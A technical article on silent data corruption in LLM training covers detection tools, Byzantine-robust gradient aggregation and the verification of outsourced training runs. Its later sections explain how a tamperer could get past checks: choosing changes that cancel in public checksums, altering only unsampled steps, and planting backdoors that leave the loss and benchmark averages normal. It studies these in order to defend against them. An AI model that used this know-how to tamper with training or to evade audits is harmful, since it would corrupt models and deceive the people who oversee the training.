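| SDCHunter | After a visible problem | Another replica | Errors that cause no visible problem or do not recur |
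| Google's replay | After suspicious metrics | A repeat of the same step | Errors that leave the metrics normal |
| TrainSDC | In every step | A second calculation and the other GPUs | Small errors outside the queries and keys, and errors in the backward pass |

A defect that corrupts the same number in the same way every time could pass all of AEGIS's comparisons, but an offline test with the right inputs would probably find it quickly. Offline tests would probably miss a defect that appears once a week, which AEGIS has a chance to catch each time it occurs.

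SDCHunter and Google's system are weakest against errors that do not disturb the loss or other metrics. This matters because 15 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS found caused no visible failure. AEGIS can catch such errors when they happen but, unlike SDCHunter, it does not compare results with other hardware. ByteDance uses both systems, so each can catch some errors that the other misses.

AEGIS and SDCHunter can both miss errors in the optimizer's calculations and in the additions of an all-reduce. AEGIS does not check these operations, and SDCHunter starts only if the damage becomes visible. Comparing weights between replicas, as Adept and Poolside do, can catch the optimizer errors but not the all-reduce errors.

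## How far the Byzantine fault model fits, and whether robust aggregation would help

The methods in the previous section find the defective GPU or repeat its work. Robust aggregation would instead leave the GPU in the job and limit the harm it can do. The job would combine the replicas' gradients with a rule such as the median, which a minority of wrong gradients cannot move far, instead of averaging them. Computer scientists designed these rules for Byzantine faults, so their value against silent data corruption depends partly on how closely a defective GPU's behavior matches the Byzantine model.

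### The model

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, state the model for training. There are n workers, which compute gradients and send them to a server. Each honest worker draws its own random sample of the data, so its gradient is noisy but correct on average. Up to f workers are Byzantine and may send any vector at all. They know the server's rule and the other workers' gradients, and they can work together. The server combines everything with a function F and updates the weights:

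w_new = w_old − η F(g₁, …, g_n)

In ordinary training F is the average. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine worker can then make the result any vector U it likes, by sending

nU − (the sum of the other gradients)

Suppose four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, which add up to 4. To turn the average into −1, a fifth worker sends 5 × (−1) − 4 = −9. The model then takes a step of normal size in the wrong direction.

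The paper gives "crashes and computation errors" as reasons to expect failures, and a wrong multiplication result from a defective GPU is a computation error. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays, biased data and attackers as reasons. *Fault Tolerant ML* (2024) likewise treats the Byzantine framework as covering random and adversarial failures.

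### Agreement and a sound result are separate goals

Lamport and colleagues set two requirements for their generals. All loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. In training, the plan corresponds to the combined gradient. An all-reduce usually meets the first requirement, but plain averaging fails the second.

Agreement becomes difficult when a faulty machine sends different values to different recipients. Lecture slides from Chalmers University of Technology (2012) give an example with three clocks. Clock A reads 10 and clock B reads 11. Clock C is faulty and sends 9 to A but 12 to B. A sets itself to the median of 9, 10 and 11, which is 10. B sets itself to the median of 10, 11 and 12, which is 11. A and B still disagree even though both used the median, a robust rule.

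A fourth machine solves the problem. Suppose one machine, the commander, sends the order v to the other three, the lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still receives v twice, from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, and follows the majority. If the commander lies instead, the lieutenants all end up with the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, tolerating f faulty machines takes at least 3f + 1 machines. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit is the same even if the machines only have to agree approximately.

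Robust aggregation with a reliable server needs fewer honest workers, since the server applies the rule once and sends everyone the result:

| Method | Workers needed | Largest f with 128 workers | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No faulty workers | 0 | Nothing if one worker is Byzantine |
| Agreement without signatures | 3f + 1 | 42 | Healthy machines use the same value, and the right one if the sender is healthy |
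| Median | 2f + 1 | 63 | Each entry lies between two honest values |
| Krum | 2f + 3 | 62 | On average the result points roughly along the true gradient, if the noise is low enough |

Unforgeable signatures make agreement possible with any number of faulty machines. But they don't help with the second requirement, because a defective GPU can sign a wrong gradient as easily as a correct one.

### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

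*Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) defines two rules that aggregate each entry of the gradient separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value across workers. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. As long as fewer than half of the workers are faulty, the median lies within the range of the honest values. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that median-based rules fail once more than half of the workers are Byzantine.

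Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, looks at whole gradients. It gives each worker i a score

s(i) = sum of ‖g_i − g_j‖² over the n − f − 2 gradients closest to g_i

and uses the gradient with the lowest score. With five workers and f = 1, each score covers the two nearest neighbours. If the workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 10⁶, the two workers at 1.0 have a score of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. Those at 0.9 and 1.1 have 0.02, and the faulty worker has about 2 × 10¹². Krum therefore returns 1.0.

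The next table compares the rules when the fifth worker should have sent 1.0. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end:

| Rule | Fifth worker sends 1.0 | Fifth worker sends 1.05 | Fifth worker sends 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 1.01 | 200,000.8 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 1.017 | 1.033 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three robust rules contain the huge error. None can recognize 1.05 as an error, because a healthy worker sent 1.1. The median and Krum ignore the small error here only because two other workers happened to send exactly 1.0. The trimmed mean gives the error more weight than the ordinary average does, because it divides by three instead of five.

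### Byzantine faults in real hardware

Aerospace engineers encountered Byzantine faults in hardware long before AI developers did. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) said that many engineers still had misconceptions about whether such faults were real, and described faults that engineers had observed. According to RVS, a website on computer-related accidents, a series of incidents in a fly-by-wire airliner's control system almost got that type of aircraft grounded.

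NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes a later case. In May 2008, while a space shuttle was loading fuel, one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the others, and eventually no two agreed. All four computers were healthy, but a cracked diode in a unit that sent them data was weakening some bits in the signal. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so some could still read the weak bits and others could not. As the crack widened, more receivers failed to read them.

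Timing can have the same effect. In experiments with TTP/C, a data bus for cars and aircraft, researchers irradiated a communication chip with heavy ions, which sometimes made it send messages slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted these messages and chips with slower clocks rejected them, which split a healthy network into two groups that could no longer communicate with each other.

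These cases show that a simple physical defect, without any attacker, can cause a system to send different information to different recipients, which is what makes agreement so difficult. A defective GPU rarely does this, because an all-reduce usually gives every replica the same wrong sum. The exception in the published record is the split between two signatures at Adept.

### Which properties fit

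The Byzantine model describes some properties of defective GPUs well and others badly:

| What the model allows | What is known about defective GPUs |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary values | Fits. Errors range from less than a thousandth to infinity |
| Plausible values | Fits. At ByteDance, 15 of 18 incidents caused no visible failure |
| Faults that come and go | Fits. The rarest confirmed defect gave one error in a hundred million replays |
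| Different values for different recipients | Possible, but rare with an all-reduce |
| Knowledge of the other workers' gradients | Does not fit |
| Collusion between faulty workers | Does not fit |
| Adapting to the defence | Does not fit |

Two of ByteDance's GPUs produced fewer errors when engineers recorded intermediate results. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to changed timing, although it looks a little like an adversary adapting to observation. A change in timing could also expose a defect instead of hiding it.

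The missing properties matter because a Byzantine worker needs them to do harm against a robust rule. Suppose four honest workers send 0.90, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.10, which average 1.0. Whatever a fifth worker sends, the median stays between 0.95 and 1.05. A worker that knows the others' values and always sends a high number can shift the median by 5% in the same direction at every step. If a defective GPU instead sends a huge positive number in one step and a huge negative number in the next, the two shifts largely cancel. Accidental faults are therefore likely to do much less harm than the theory's worst case.

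Accidental faults can still be related. Chips of the same design can share a weakness, as the large differences between processor designs at Alibaba suggest, and a cooling failure heats many machines at once. Zheng and colleagues, however, call defective GPUs "rare and independent", and SDCHunter relies on at least one replica being healthy. To shift a median far, related faults would have to affect the same entry in more than half of the replicas during the same step. A design flaw that made every GPU compute the same wrong result would do that, and no rule for combining gradients could then help.

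### What counts as a worker

The theoretical limits are expressed in terms of workers. A worker here is a replica, not a GPU, because one defective GPU can corrupt the gradients of its whole replica.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a Meta training job that used 128-way data parallelism on about 16,000 GPUs. That makes 128 replicas of 16,384 / 128 = 128 GPUs each, and each replica is one worker in the Byzantine model. One defective GPU is 0.006% of the GPUs but can corrupt 0.8% of the workers. If 0.13% of the GPUs were defective, one of the shares that ByteDance's count could imply, the job would have about 21 defective GPUs. If these were scattered at random, they would be in about 19 replicas, or 15% of the workers. If the share reached 0.54%, or about 89 GPUs, half of the replicas would contain a defective GPU.

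These GPUs would not all make errors at the same time. At ByteDance's rate, a job of this size would have a detected incident about every five days. In most steps f would be zero, and in nearly all the others it would be one, far below the limits for the median and Krum.

The margin is smaller in jobs with fewer replicas. Meta also splits long texts across several GPUs, which makes each replica larger. If a job split every text across 16 GPUs and left the rest of the layout unchanged, each replica would use 2,048 GPUs. The job would then have only eight workers, and Krum could tolerate two faulty ones.

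Some errors affect only part of a replica. If a GPU miscalculates a weight gradient, the error stays in the slice that GPU holds. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) studies a model in which different workers can be wrong in different entries, and proves that Krum does not withstand it. Suppose each of five workers has one wrong entry, each in a different place. Krum returns one of the five gradients, so its result always contains an error. The coordinate-wise median has at least four correct values for every entry. A rule that works entry by entry or slice by slice is therefore a better match for defective GPUs than one that selects a whole gradient.

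### Large errors

Robust aggregation would help most with large errors that recur. After ordinary averaging, clipping shrinks the healthy gradients along with such an error, so every replica loses the step. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest value of each entry would remove the error and keep almost everything else. The job could then continue before anyone found the defective GPU. This would especially help with defects like the one on node 14, which may recur too often for repeating a step to work.

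A median would also keep a single infinity from reaching the other replicas, since infinity sorts as the highest value. The software would have to remove NaN before sorting, because NaN is neither higher nor lower than any number.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives a theoretical estimate of the remaining error. With n workers, s training examples per worker and a share α of Byzantine workers, the error of the trimmed mean is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most about

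α/√s + 1/√(sn)

The first term is the extra error that Byzantine workers can cause, and the second is the ordinary error from limited data. With one bad worker in 128, the first term is about one-eleventh of the second. The median has an additional 1/s term but needs weaker assumptions about the data.

However, simpler methods already provide much of this protection. Clipping, checking for NaNs and rerunning suspicious steps as Google does all limit the damage with little extra computation. If a defect ruins one step in a thousand, a perfect rule would save 0.1% of the computation, so a robust rule would have to add less computation than that to be worth using for this reason alone.

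A job could also clip each replica's gradient before averaging. With 128 replicas and a limit of twice the normal norm, one faulty replica could shift the average by at most 2/128 (1.6%) of the normal norm. The other 127 would contribute as usual, and the job could keep its ordinary all-reduce. Software that averages each layer's gradient as soon as it is ready would need a separate limit for each layer, because the norm of the whole gradient is not yet known.

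Robust aggregation rules also make defects easier to overlook. If the rule discards a replica's wrong values, the loss stays normal and the defective GPU stays in the job, where its errors may become more frequent. To find that GPU, operators would have to record which replica the rule discards most often. ByteDance's AEGIS and Xia and colleagues' TrainSDC already flag outliers among replicas or GPUs without changing how the job combines gradients. Flagging outliers suits accidental faults because a defective GPU does not adjust its errors to stay below a detection threshold.

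### Small errors and ordinary variation

On the 15 defective nodes in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, the gradient error was never more than 5.1% of the gradient's norm. Healthy replicas also differ from each other, because each one processes different text. Suppose, for illustration, that this random variation is as large as the gradient itself. Two healthy replicas then typically differ by √2 ≈ 1.414 times the norm. If one of them also has an unrelated error of 5.1%, they differ by

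√(2 + 0.051²) ≈ 1.415

Krum would probably not distinguish such a small error from ordinary differences between batches. If it happened to select the defective replica, the full 5.1% error would reach the model. Averaging reduces the error to 0.051 / 128, or 0.04% of the norm. The average's random variation is 1/√128, or 8.8%, about 220 times as large.

Small errors could matter more if they always pointed in the same direction, because they would add up over many steps, whereas random variation partly cancels. A defect that keeps flipping the same bits could conceivably cause such errors. A shift of 0.04% of a step, repeated for 10,000 steps, adds up to four full steps in the wrong direction. That is not much in a run of this length, and later gradients may correct some of it. But a robust aggregation rule would not prevent it, since each contribution looks normal.

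### What robust rules cost

Krum uses one worker's gradient and discards the rest. With 128 replicas, this makes the random variation about 11 times as large as with the average. Its guarantee also holds only if the gradients are accurate to begin with. Blanchard and colleagues require the typical noise of one worker to be smaller than ‖g‖ / κ, where

κ = √(2(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)))

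*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses the same condition. For n = 128 and f = 1, κ is about 16, so the noise must stay below 6% of the gradient's norm. For f = 62, the largest number that Krum allows, κ is about 504 and the noise must stay below 0.2%. A replica with only 6% noise would already have a very good gradient, so there would be little reason to average it with 127 others. Large training jobs probably do not meet the condition.

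Krum may still work when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) derives tighter bounds for Krum and gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring gradients, which reduces the noise, and its bounds are never worse than Krum's. Practitioners had already preferred it for years.

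The median wastes less of the replicas' work than Krum does, but still a lot. For normally distributed values and many workers, its variance is π/2 times that of the average, so the median of 128 replicas is as precise as the average of about 81. In the Llama 3 layout, this would be like losing the work of 47 replicas, or about 6,000 GPUs, in every step. This would slow training less if the batch were so large that noise hardly limited progress. A trimmed mean that drops only two of 128 values is nearly as precise as the average.

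Gradients are often far from normally distributed, which causes a different problem. A language model has a table with one row of weights for each token, and in many models a row gets a gradient only if its token occurs in the batch. Suppose a rare word occurs in only one of five replicas' shares of the batch, and the gradients for one of its weights are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The average is 1, but the median and trimmed mean are both 0, so under either robust rule the model learns nothing about this word from the batch. These five numbers alone are not enough to determine whether the 5 comes from a rare word or a defective GPU.

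Using a median also changes the communication, because a median needs all the separate values of an entry in one place, whereas a ring all-reduce passes on only partial sums. If each of 128 machines handled 1/128 of the entries, it would have to receive them from the other 127. The amount of data would be about the same as in the first phase of the ring, but every machine would have to send data to every other, and switches that add gradients in the network would not help.

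Exact voting would avoid the statistical problems. If three replicas processed the same text with deterministic software, the healthy ones would match bit for bit, so even the smallest error in one replica would be detectable. But the job would process only a third as much text. Blanchard and colleagues reject this approach because it defeats the purpose of distributing the work. SDCHunter can use a similar comparison because it runs only after a visible problem.

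### Errors outside the guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable. Large training jobs usually have no separate server, because the GPUs combine the gradients themselves. Llama 3's training split the model, the gradients and the optimizer data across replicas, so each GPU was responsible for a slice of roughly 25 million of the 405 billion weights. With robust aggregation in this layout, a defective GPU would be both a worker and the server for its slice. It would be one of 128 workers, so the median could limit the effect of its errors. But if it miscalculated the median as the server, the other replicas would receive the full error.

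Several GPUs could combine the same slice and compare their results. Two could detect an error, and three could outvote one faulty GPU, as long as they all received the same inputs. If different GPUs received different values from the same worker, healthy GPUs could compute different medians, as in the clock example.

NASA describes a related problem in control systems whose selectors output the middle value of three sensors. Some selectors also block a sensor whose reading is too far from the last output. If two selectors read a changing signal at slightly different moments, one may block the highest sensor and the other the lowest, and they can then disagree permanently. Training jobs can avoid this by deciding once per step which replicas to exclude and sending that decision to all replicas.

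Robust rules also can't replace the all-reduce within a tensor-parallel group. There the GPUs contribute different parts of a sum, not several estimates of the same number, so a median of the parts would be useless. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the optimizer, which runs after the aggregation.

### No test on defective GPUs

No published experiment appears to have tested robust aggregation on real defective GPUs or on error patterns from them. The closest work is *Flag Aggregator* (2023), which lists hardware failures as one cause of wrong gradients. Its method finds a set of directions that most workers' gradients share and uses those directions to combine the gradients. *Flag Aggregator* claims resilience to Byzantine attacks "encompassing physical failures", but this is not evidence about chips whose errors depend on the numbers they process.

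Research on silent data corruption has mostly focused on methods other than robust aggregation. Xia and colleagues divide the existing defences for language-model training into watching training signals, checking selected calculations, identifying faulty devices and duplicating work, and do not list robust aggregation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* describes the effect of combining gradients across replicas as an open question.

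A useful test would train the same model with ordinary averaging, per-replica clipping, and a trimmed mean, each time with one known defective node among many healthy replicas. It would also need to run each version on healthy hardware only, because a rule that slows learning by 1% on every step could easily do more harm than the faults it protects against.

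## What accidental faults teach about deliberate tampering

Robust aggregation limits the effect of a wrong gradient whether a defective chip or an attacker produced it. The same might seem true of the other defences against silent corruption, and an operator could argue as follows:

1. Training fleets already survive arbitrary wrong values from defective chips.
2. The checks that detect these values respond to any wrong value, whatever caused it.
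3. Therefore a fleet that copes with defective chips can also cope with tampering.

Tampering means someone changes a training run on purpose. The attacker could be an intruder, an employee, or a company that a customer has paid to do the training. Both premises hold for most accidental faults, but an attacker can choose changes for which they fail.

### Random errors and chosen errors

Fifteen of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused no visible failure, and most models fine-tuned on defective nodes were about as good as those from healthy ones. This is good evidence that training tolerates the accidental errors chips typically make. It is weaker evidence that training would tolerate arbitrary errors, such as those an attacker might choose, because a few accidental faults did serious damage. Two models fine-tuned on the same defective node, for example, scored 0%.

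An accidental error also has no target. In a model with d weights, an error in a random direction has only about 1/√d of its size along any particular direction, or about 1/89,000 for a model with eight billion weights. An attacker who chooses the direction can therefore move the weights about 89,000 times as far along it as a random error of the same size would. Real hardware errors follow the layout of the computation and are not completely random, so the exact factor doesn't apply to them, but they have no particular tendency to point where an attacker would want.

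Engineers usually judge whether a run has survived a fault by its loss and average benchmark scores, but average scores can miss deliberate tampering. *OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026), which presents a method for checking outsourced training, tested a provider that altered gradients to change the model's answers on selected inputs. The average scores stayed nearly the same. The altered runs also passed each of three earlier verification methods in at least one test. One of these methods compares weights with a tolerance for normal rounding differences, and the changes fell within that tolerance.

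An attacker may not need many changes either. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a few training examples were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. An operator who watched only the loss would probably consider such a run healthy.

### Signatures, checksums and secret keys

A check compares two results and reports a mismatch, so an attacker who can make the two results agree will pass it. The second premise wrongly assumes that a check recognizes wrong values.

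If an accident changes numbers at random, a 32-bit XOR signature like those in AEGIS stays the same by chance about once in 4.3 billion cases. Someone tampering deliberately can keep the signature the same by choosing changes that cancel each other, because the rule for computing it is public and uses no secret.

Changes can also cancel out in a checksum for a matrix product. In the earlier example, changing a row from 43 and 50 to 51 and 42 leaves its sum at 93. A standard remedy is to multiply each column by a random number before adding them. With 1 and 3 as the random numbers, the correct row gives 43 + 3 × 50 = 193, while the altered row gives 51 + 3 × 42 = 177. This works against an attacker only if the numbers stay secret until the GPU has finished computing the product.

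A check can also resist deliberate changes without relying on a secret. Cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256 follow a public rule, but nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses such hashes to compare the states of training runs. On an Apple M3 chip, hashing the weights and optimizer data took about 2.5 seconds for a model with one billion weights and 15 seconds for one with eight billion. That is acceptable for an occasional checkpoint but far too slow for every operation.

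A hash doesn't help if the attacker can replace both the data and the stored hash. A keyed code solves this problem, because computing a valid one requires a secret key. The operator then has to keep the key off any machine an attacker might control.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tests a public check against an attacker. The system records a short summary of the weights after each update. Liu and Sharma used an optimizer to search for changes to a model with 100 million weights that would alter its behaviour but not the summary. The check detected every change they report. This is a more demanding test than random bit flips, but it covers one small model and one kind of search, and a better search might succeed.

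The error-detecting codes on connections between GPUs don't authenticate the sender. The receiver recomputes the code from the message and compares it with the one that arrived. A machine that sends a false gradient computes a correct code for it, and anyone else who manages to insert a message can do the same. Lei and colleagues saw no communication errors, but this is evidence only about noise on the connections, not about forged messages. Error-correcting memory has the same limit, since it stores a false number with valid check bits.

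### Machines that check themselves

AEGIS usually repeats a calculation on the same GPU, and software under an attacker's control can return the same false result both times or report a match without comparing the results.

SDCHunter avoids this problem by replaying the calculation on a different machine, which works as long as at least one replica is healthy. That is a reasonable assumption for independent hardware defects, but an attacker who changes the software on every machine can make all replicas wrong in the same way. Zheng and colleagues would then use known-good machines, but these help only if they did not load the altered software too.

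Replaying a training run can't reveal that someone altered its input data beforehand, because every healthy machine will compute the same result from the altered data. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a related limit for records of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Exact replay can show that nobody altered a record afterwards, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it.

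So the value of a replay depends on how much the attacker controls. The table assumes that the replay covers the affected step and that healthy machines produce identical bits:

| What the attacker can change | Repeat on the same machine | Replay on another machine at the site | Replay elsewhere with clean software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values, by causing hardware faults | Usually detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
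| Software on one machine | May miss it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Software on every machine at the site | May miss it | May miss it | Detects it |
| Data or code before the run | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the auditor has the originals |

### One event or five hundred

Operators check only a sample of operations to save computing time. If they check each operation with probability p, and a wrong result occurs k times, the chance of checking at least one wrong result is

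P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, use the same formula for audits of outsourced fine-tuning. If operators check 1% of operations, the chances are:

| Number of wrong results | Chance of checking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

If an operator rechecks a random 1% of operations, a defective GPU that produces 500 wrong results has a 99.3% chance of being caught at least once. An attacker who needs only one wrong result has a 1% chance of being caught. To raise that chance to 99.3%, the operator would have to recheck 99.3% of all operations, which would nearly double the computation needed for training.

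Checking later steps doesn't make up for missing the event that altered the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia et al.) points out that each later step can be a correct calculation from the altered weights, so checking that step alone finds nothing wrong.

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared training data while replaying only 1% of updates. In their tests, the changes were spread evenly over the run, so there were many altered updates to find. The result is encouraging for detecting attacks that need repeated changes, but at that replay rate the chance of catching a single altered update is still about 1%.

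The sample also has to be unpredictable. Checking every hundredth operation works about as well as random sampling against most defects, because their errors don't depend on the schedule. But an attacker who knows the schedule can tamper only with operations that won't be checked. In *ReplayAudit*, the company doing the training must therefore publish hashes of its records before anyone draws the sample. If it changed the records later, they would no longer match the hashes.

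Checking suspicious steps first, as Google does for Gemini, is more efficient only if the altered steps look suspicious. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by sudden changes in the loss and by the size of the weight updates. In runs of 200 steps, the high-ranking group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 steps where the trainer had skipped the update. In timing tests that aimed for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, this ranking cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases with altered learning rates. When none of the skipped updates ranked high, the audit took 38% longer than one with a random sample.

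### What carries over

Watching the loss curve is a poor way to detect either accidental faults or deliberate tampering. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it found only 16% of injected faults, even though nobody had designed those faults to stay hidden. It would probably find a smaller share of careful tampering.

Without deterministic training, a replay differs slightly from the original run even when nothing is wrong, and an attacker can hide small changes within that difference. Determinism also removes this difference, as long as the replay runs on the same type of hardware. Operators who already use it to find defective GPUs get this security benefit with almost no extra overhead.

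Replaying work on independent machines can also detect tampering, but the machines need to be more independent than they do for accidental faults. Replaying the work on a different GPU is usually enough to find a defective one. To be useful against tampering, the second machine should also get its software and data from a source that the attacker can't change, and preferably have different administrators.

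Operators can also remove suspicious machines before they know the cause, as ByteDance does with SDCHunter. This makes sense in a suspected attack too, because removal stops the machine's false values whether a bad circuit or altered software produced them. However, it doesn't lock out an attacker who has access to the whole cluster or can change the next checkpoint.

### Accident or attack?

A confirmed wrong result is weak evidence of an attack, because large fleets produce so many by accident. A job that runs on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days uses 21.6 million GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, it would have about 11 accidental incidents.

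Suppose the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will tamper with the run, and that this would cause exactly one alarm. The expected number of alarms from tampering is 0.01, compared with 11 from accidents. The probability that a given alarm is due to tampering is then roughly

0.01 / (11 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09%

or about one in 1,100. Even if the operator somehow knew that one of the alarms came from tampering, any given alarm would have only a one in 12 chance of being the right one. These figures count only confirmed errors. Before confirmation the odds are worse still, since 94% of Google's repeated steps turned out to be false alarms.

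Whether an error recurs can change this estimate. All of ByteDance's incidents recurred on the same GPUs, so an error that recurs on one device looks like an ordinary defect, especially if it persists when the GPU is moved to another machine with newly installed software. An error that never recurs is more suspicious. Suppose that 10% of natural faults and 90% of deliberate changes fail to recur in tests. A failure to recur then multiplies the odds of tampering by nine, but raises its probability only from 0.09% to about 0.8%.

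A fault that does not recur is not a sign of tampering, because real defects often fail to recur. Manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in more than a third of the chips that Google returned to them. A normal hardware log is not a sign of tampering either, because the logs of ByteDance's defective GPUs also looked normal.

Errors that recur on the same machine or GPU could still come from an attack. Malicious software on one machine would cause errors there repeatedly, and altered firmware might move with the GPU. An attacker can also induce memory faults through Rowhammer, an effect known for more than a decade, in which one program's memory accesses flip bits in memory that belongs to another. Some memory chips are more prone to it than others, so later tests could find a real physical weakness even if someone had exploited it deliberately.

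Identical wrong results on several replicas would suggest a shared cause, since independent defects are very unlikely to produce them. But that cause is more often a software bug, like the one that set off an alarm in AEGIS, than an attack.

Operators may mistake tampering for a bad chip. Engineers who once blamed their own code for hardware faults may start to blame a defective GPU for any strange result when they expect 11 hardware incidents in 90 days. The usual response can also destroy evidence, because engineers restart the machine, which may clear malicious software from its memory, or send the GPU back to the manufacturer.

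Zheng and colleagues recommend recording the computation that triggered the alarm so that engineers can replay it and confirm rare defects. The same record would help a security investigation. Engineers could also copy the machine's software and firmware before restarting it, then compare the copy with the approved versions. With only about 11 confirmed incidents in 90 days, they could do this every time.

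### Checking trainers that may be dishonest

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 use reproducible training to check the work of companies that the customer doesn't trust. Arun and colleagues, most of them at Gensyn, use refereed delegation, in which a customer gives the same job to two or more trainers. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power identifies which trainer is wrong.

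Suppose two trainers each complete a run of 8,000 steps and disagree about the final weights. Each sends the referee hashes of 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. The referee finds the first pair that differs, and the trainers rerun the 400 steps before it, sending hashes every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps in which the new hashes first differ and send a hash for each step. This identifies the first disputed step after each trainer has rerun 420 steps, about 5% of the run. They compare hashes of the individual operations in that step, and the referee recomputes only the first operation whose result is in dispute.

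This guarantees the right result even if only one trainer is honest. But if all the trainers agree on a false result, there is no dispute to resolve, so Arun and colleagues want trainers that are unlikely to collude or share a data centre.

The method at least doubles the computation, because two trainers do the same work. It also requires different types of hardware to produce identical bits, which made training a model with one billion weights take 67% longer on an A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Together, these requirements bring the total to about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs can verify a single untrusted trainer, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they require at least 10,000 times the original computation.

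The 2025 software worked only on single GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended the approach to 48 H100s and trained a model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can replay one of its training steps on ordinary hardware, including Apple computers, and compare the result bit for bit. Their software was 5 to 7 times slower than an optimized version, and hashing the training state added about six seconds per step. On all 48 GPUs, a step took about 28 seconds with hashing, while the optimized version took about four seconds without it.

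This overhead is far higher than that of deterministic training at ByteDance, which only has to produce identical bits on the company's own GPUs with fixed settings. Donaghy and colleagues need identical bits from any supported processor, so they have to give up many of the fast methods that each type of chip offers. In return, outsiders can check whether the published data and procedure produced the model, though not whether the data are free of bias or harmful examples.

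*OVIG* doesn't require bit-identical results. Su and colleagues first run the same training on several types of GPU to measure how much the gradients normally differ. A committee then replays randomly chosen parts of the provider's run and rejects differences outside the normal range. The committee compares the whole distribution of differences because an average can hide large changes to a few values. The method added 14.3% to the computation, and no attack in the tests succeeded, including those designed to stay within the normal range. It doesn't cover tampering with the optimizer's stored data or changes that barely affect the gradients.

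The proposals also differ in what the customer has to trust:

| Proposal | Measured cost | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Arun and colleagues | At least twice the computation, plus 67% more training time in one test | At least one honest trainer |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 5 to 7 times slower, plus six seconds per step | Enough volunteers to replay the steps |
| Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A program on the trainer's machine that the trainer can't manipulate |
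| Su and colleagues | 14.3% more computation | An honest majority on the committee |
| Xia and colleagues | From 67% less to 38% more audit time than random sampling | An auditor with access to the data and checkpoints |

The overheads are not directly comparable because the researchers used different models and counted different parts of the work. All of these tests were much smaller than the largest training runs.

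In large training runs, accidental faults become a problem for verification itself. Donaghy and colleagues used about 32,000 GPU-hours, so at ByteDance's incident rate their run had less than a 2% chance of a silent data corruption incident. Two honest trainers with 10,000 GPUs each would each expect about 11 incidents in 90 days, and their results would almost certainly differ. The referee would find the first point where they disagree, reject the trainer whose hardware failed there, and accept the other's result, including any later errors in that run.

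An honest trainer could also lose money because of a defective chip. In *OVIG*, providers leave a deposit, which they lose if the committee rejects their work. The normal range covers rounding differences between healthy GPUs, so a large hardware error would fall outside it just as tampering would. To prevent this, trainers would have to find and correct silent corruption before submitting their results, or the rules would have to let them repeat a disputed step before losing their deposit.
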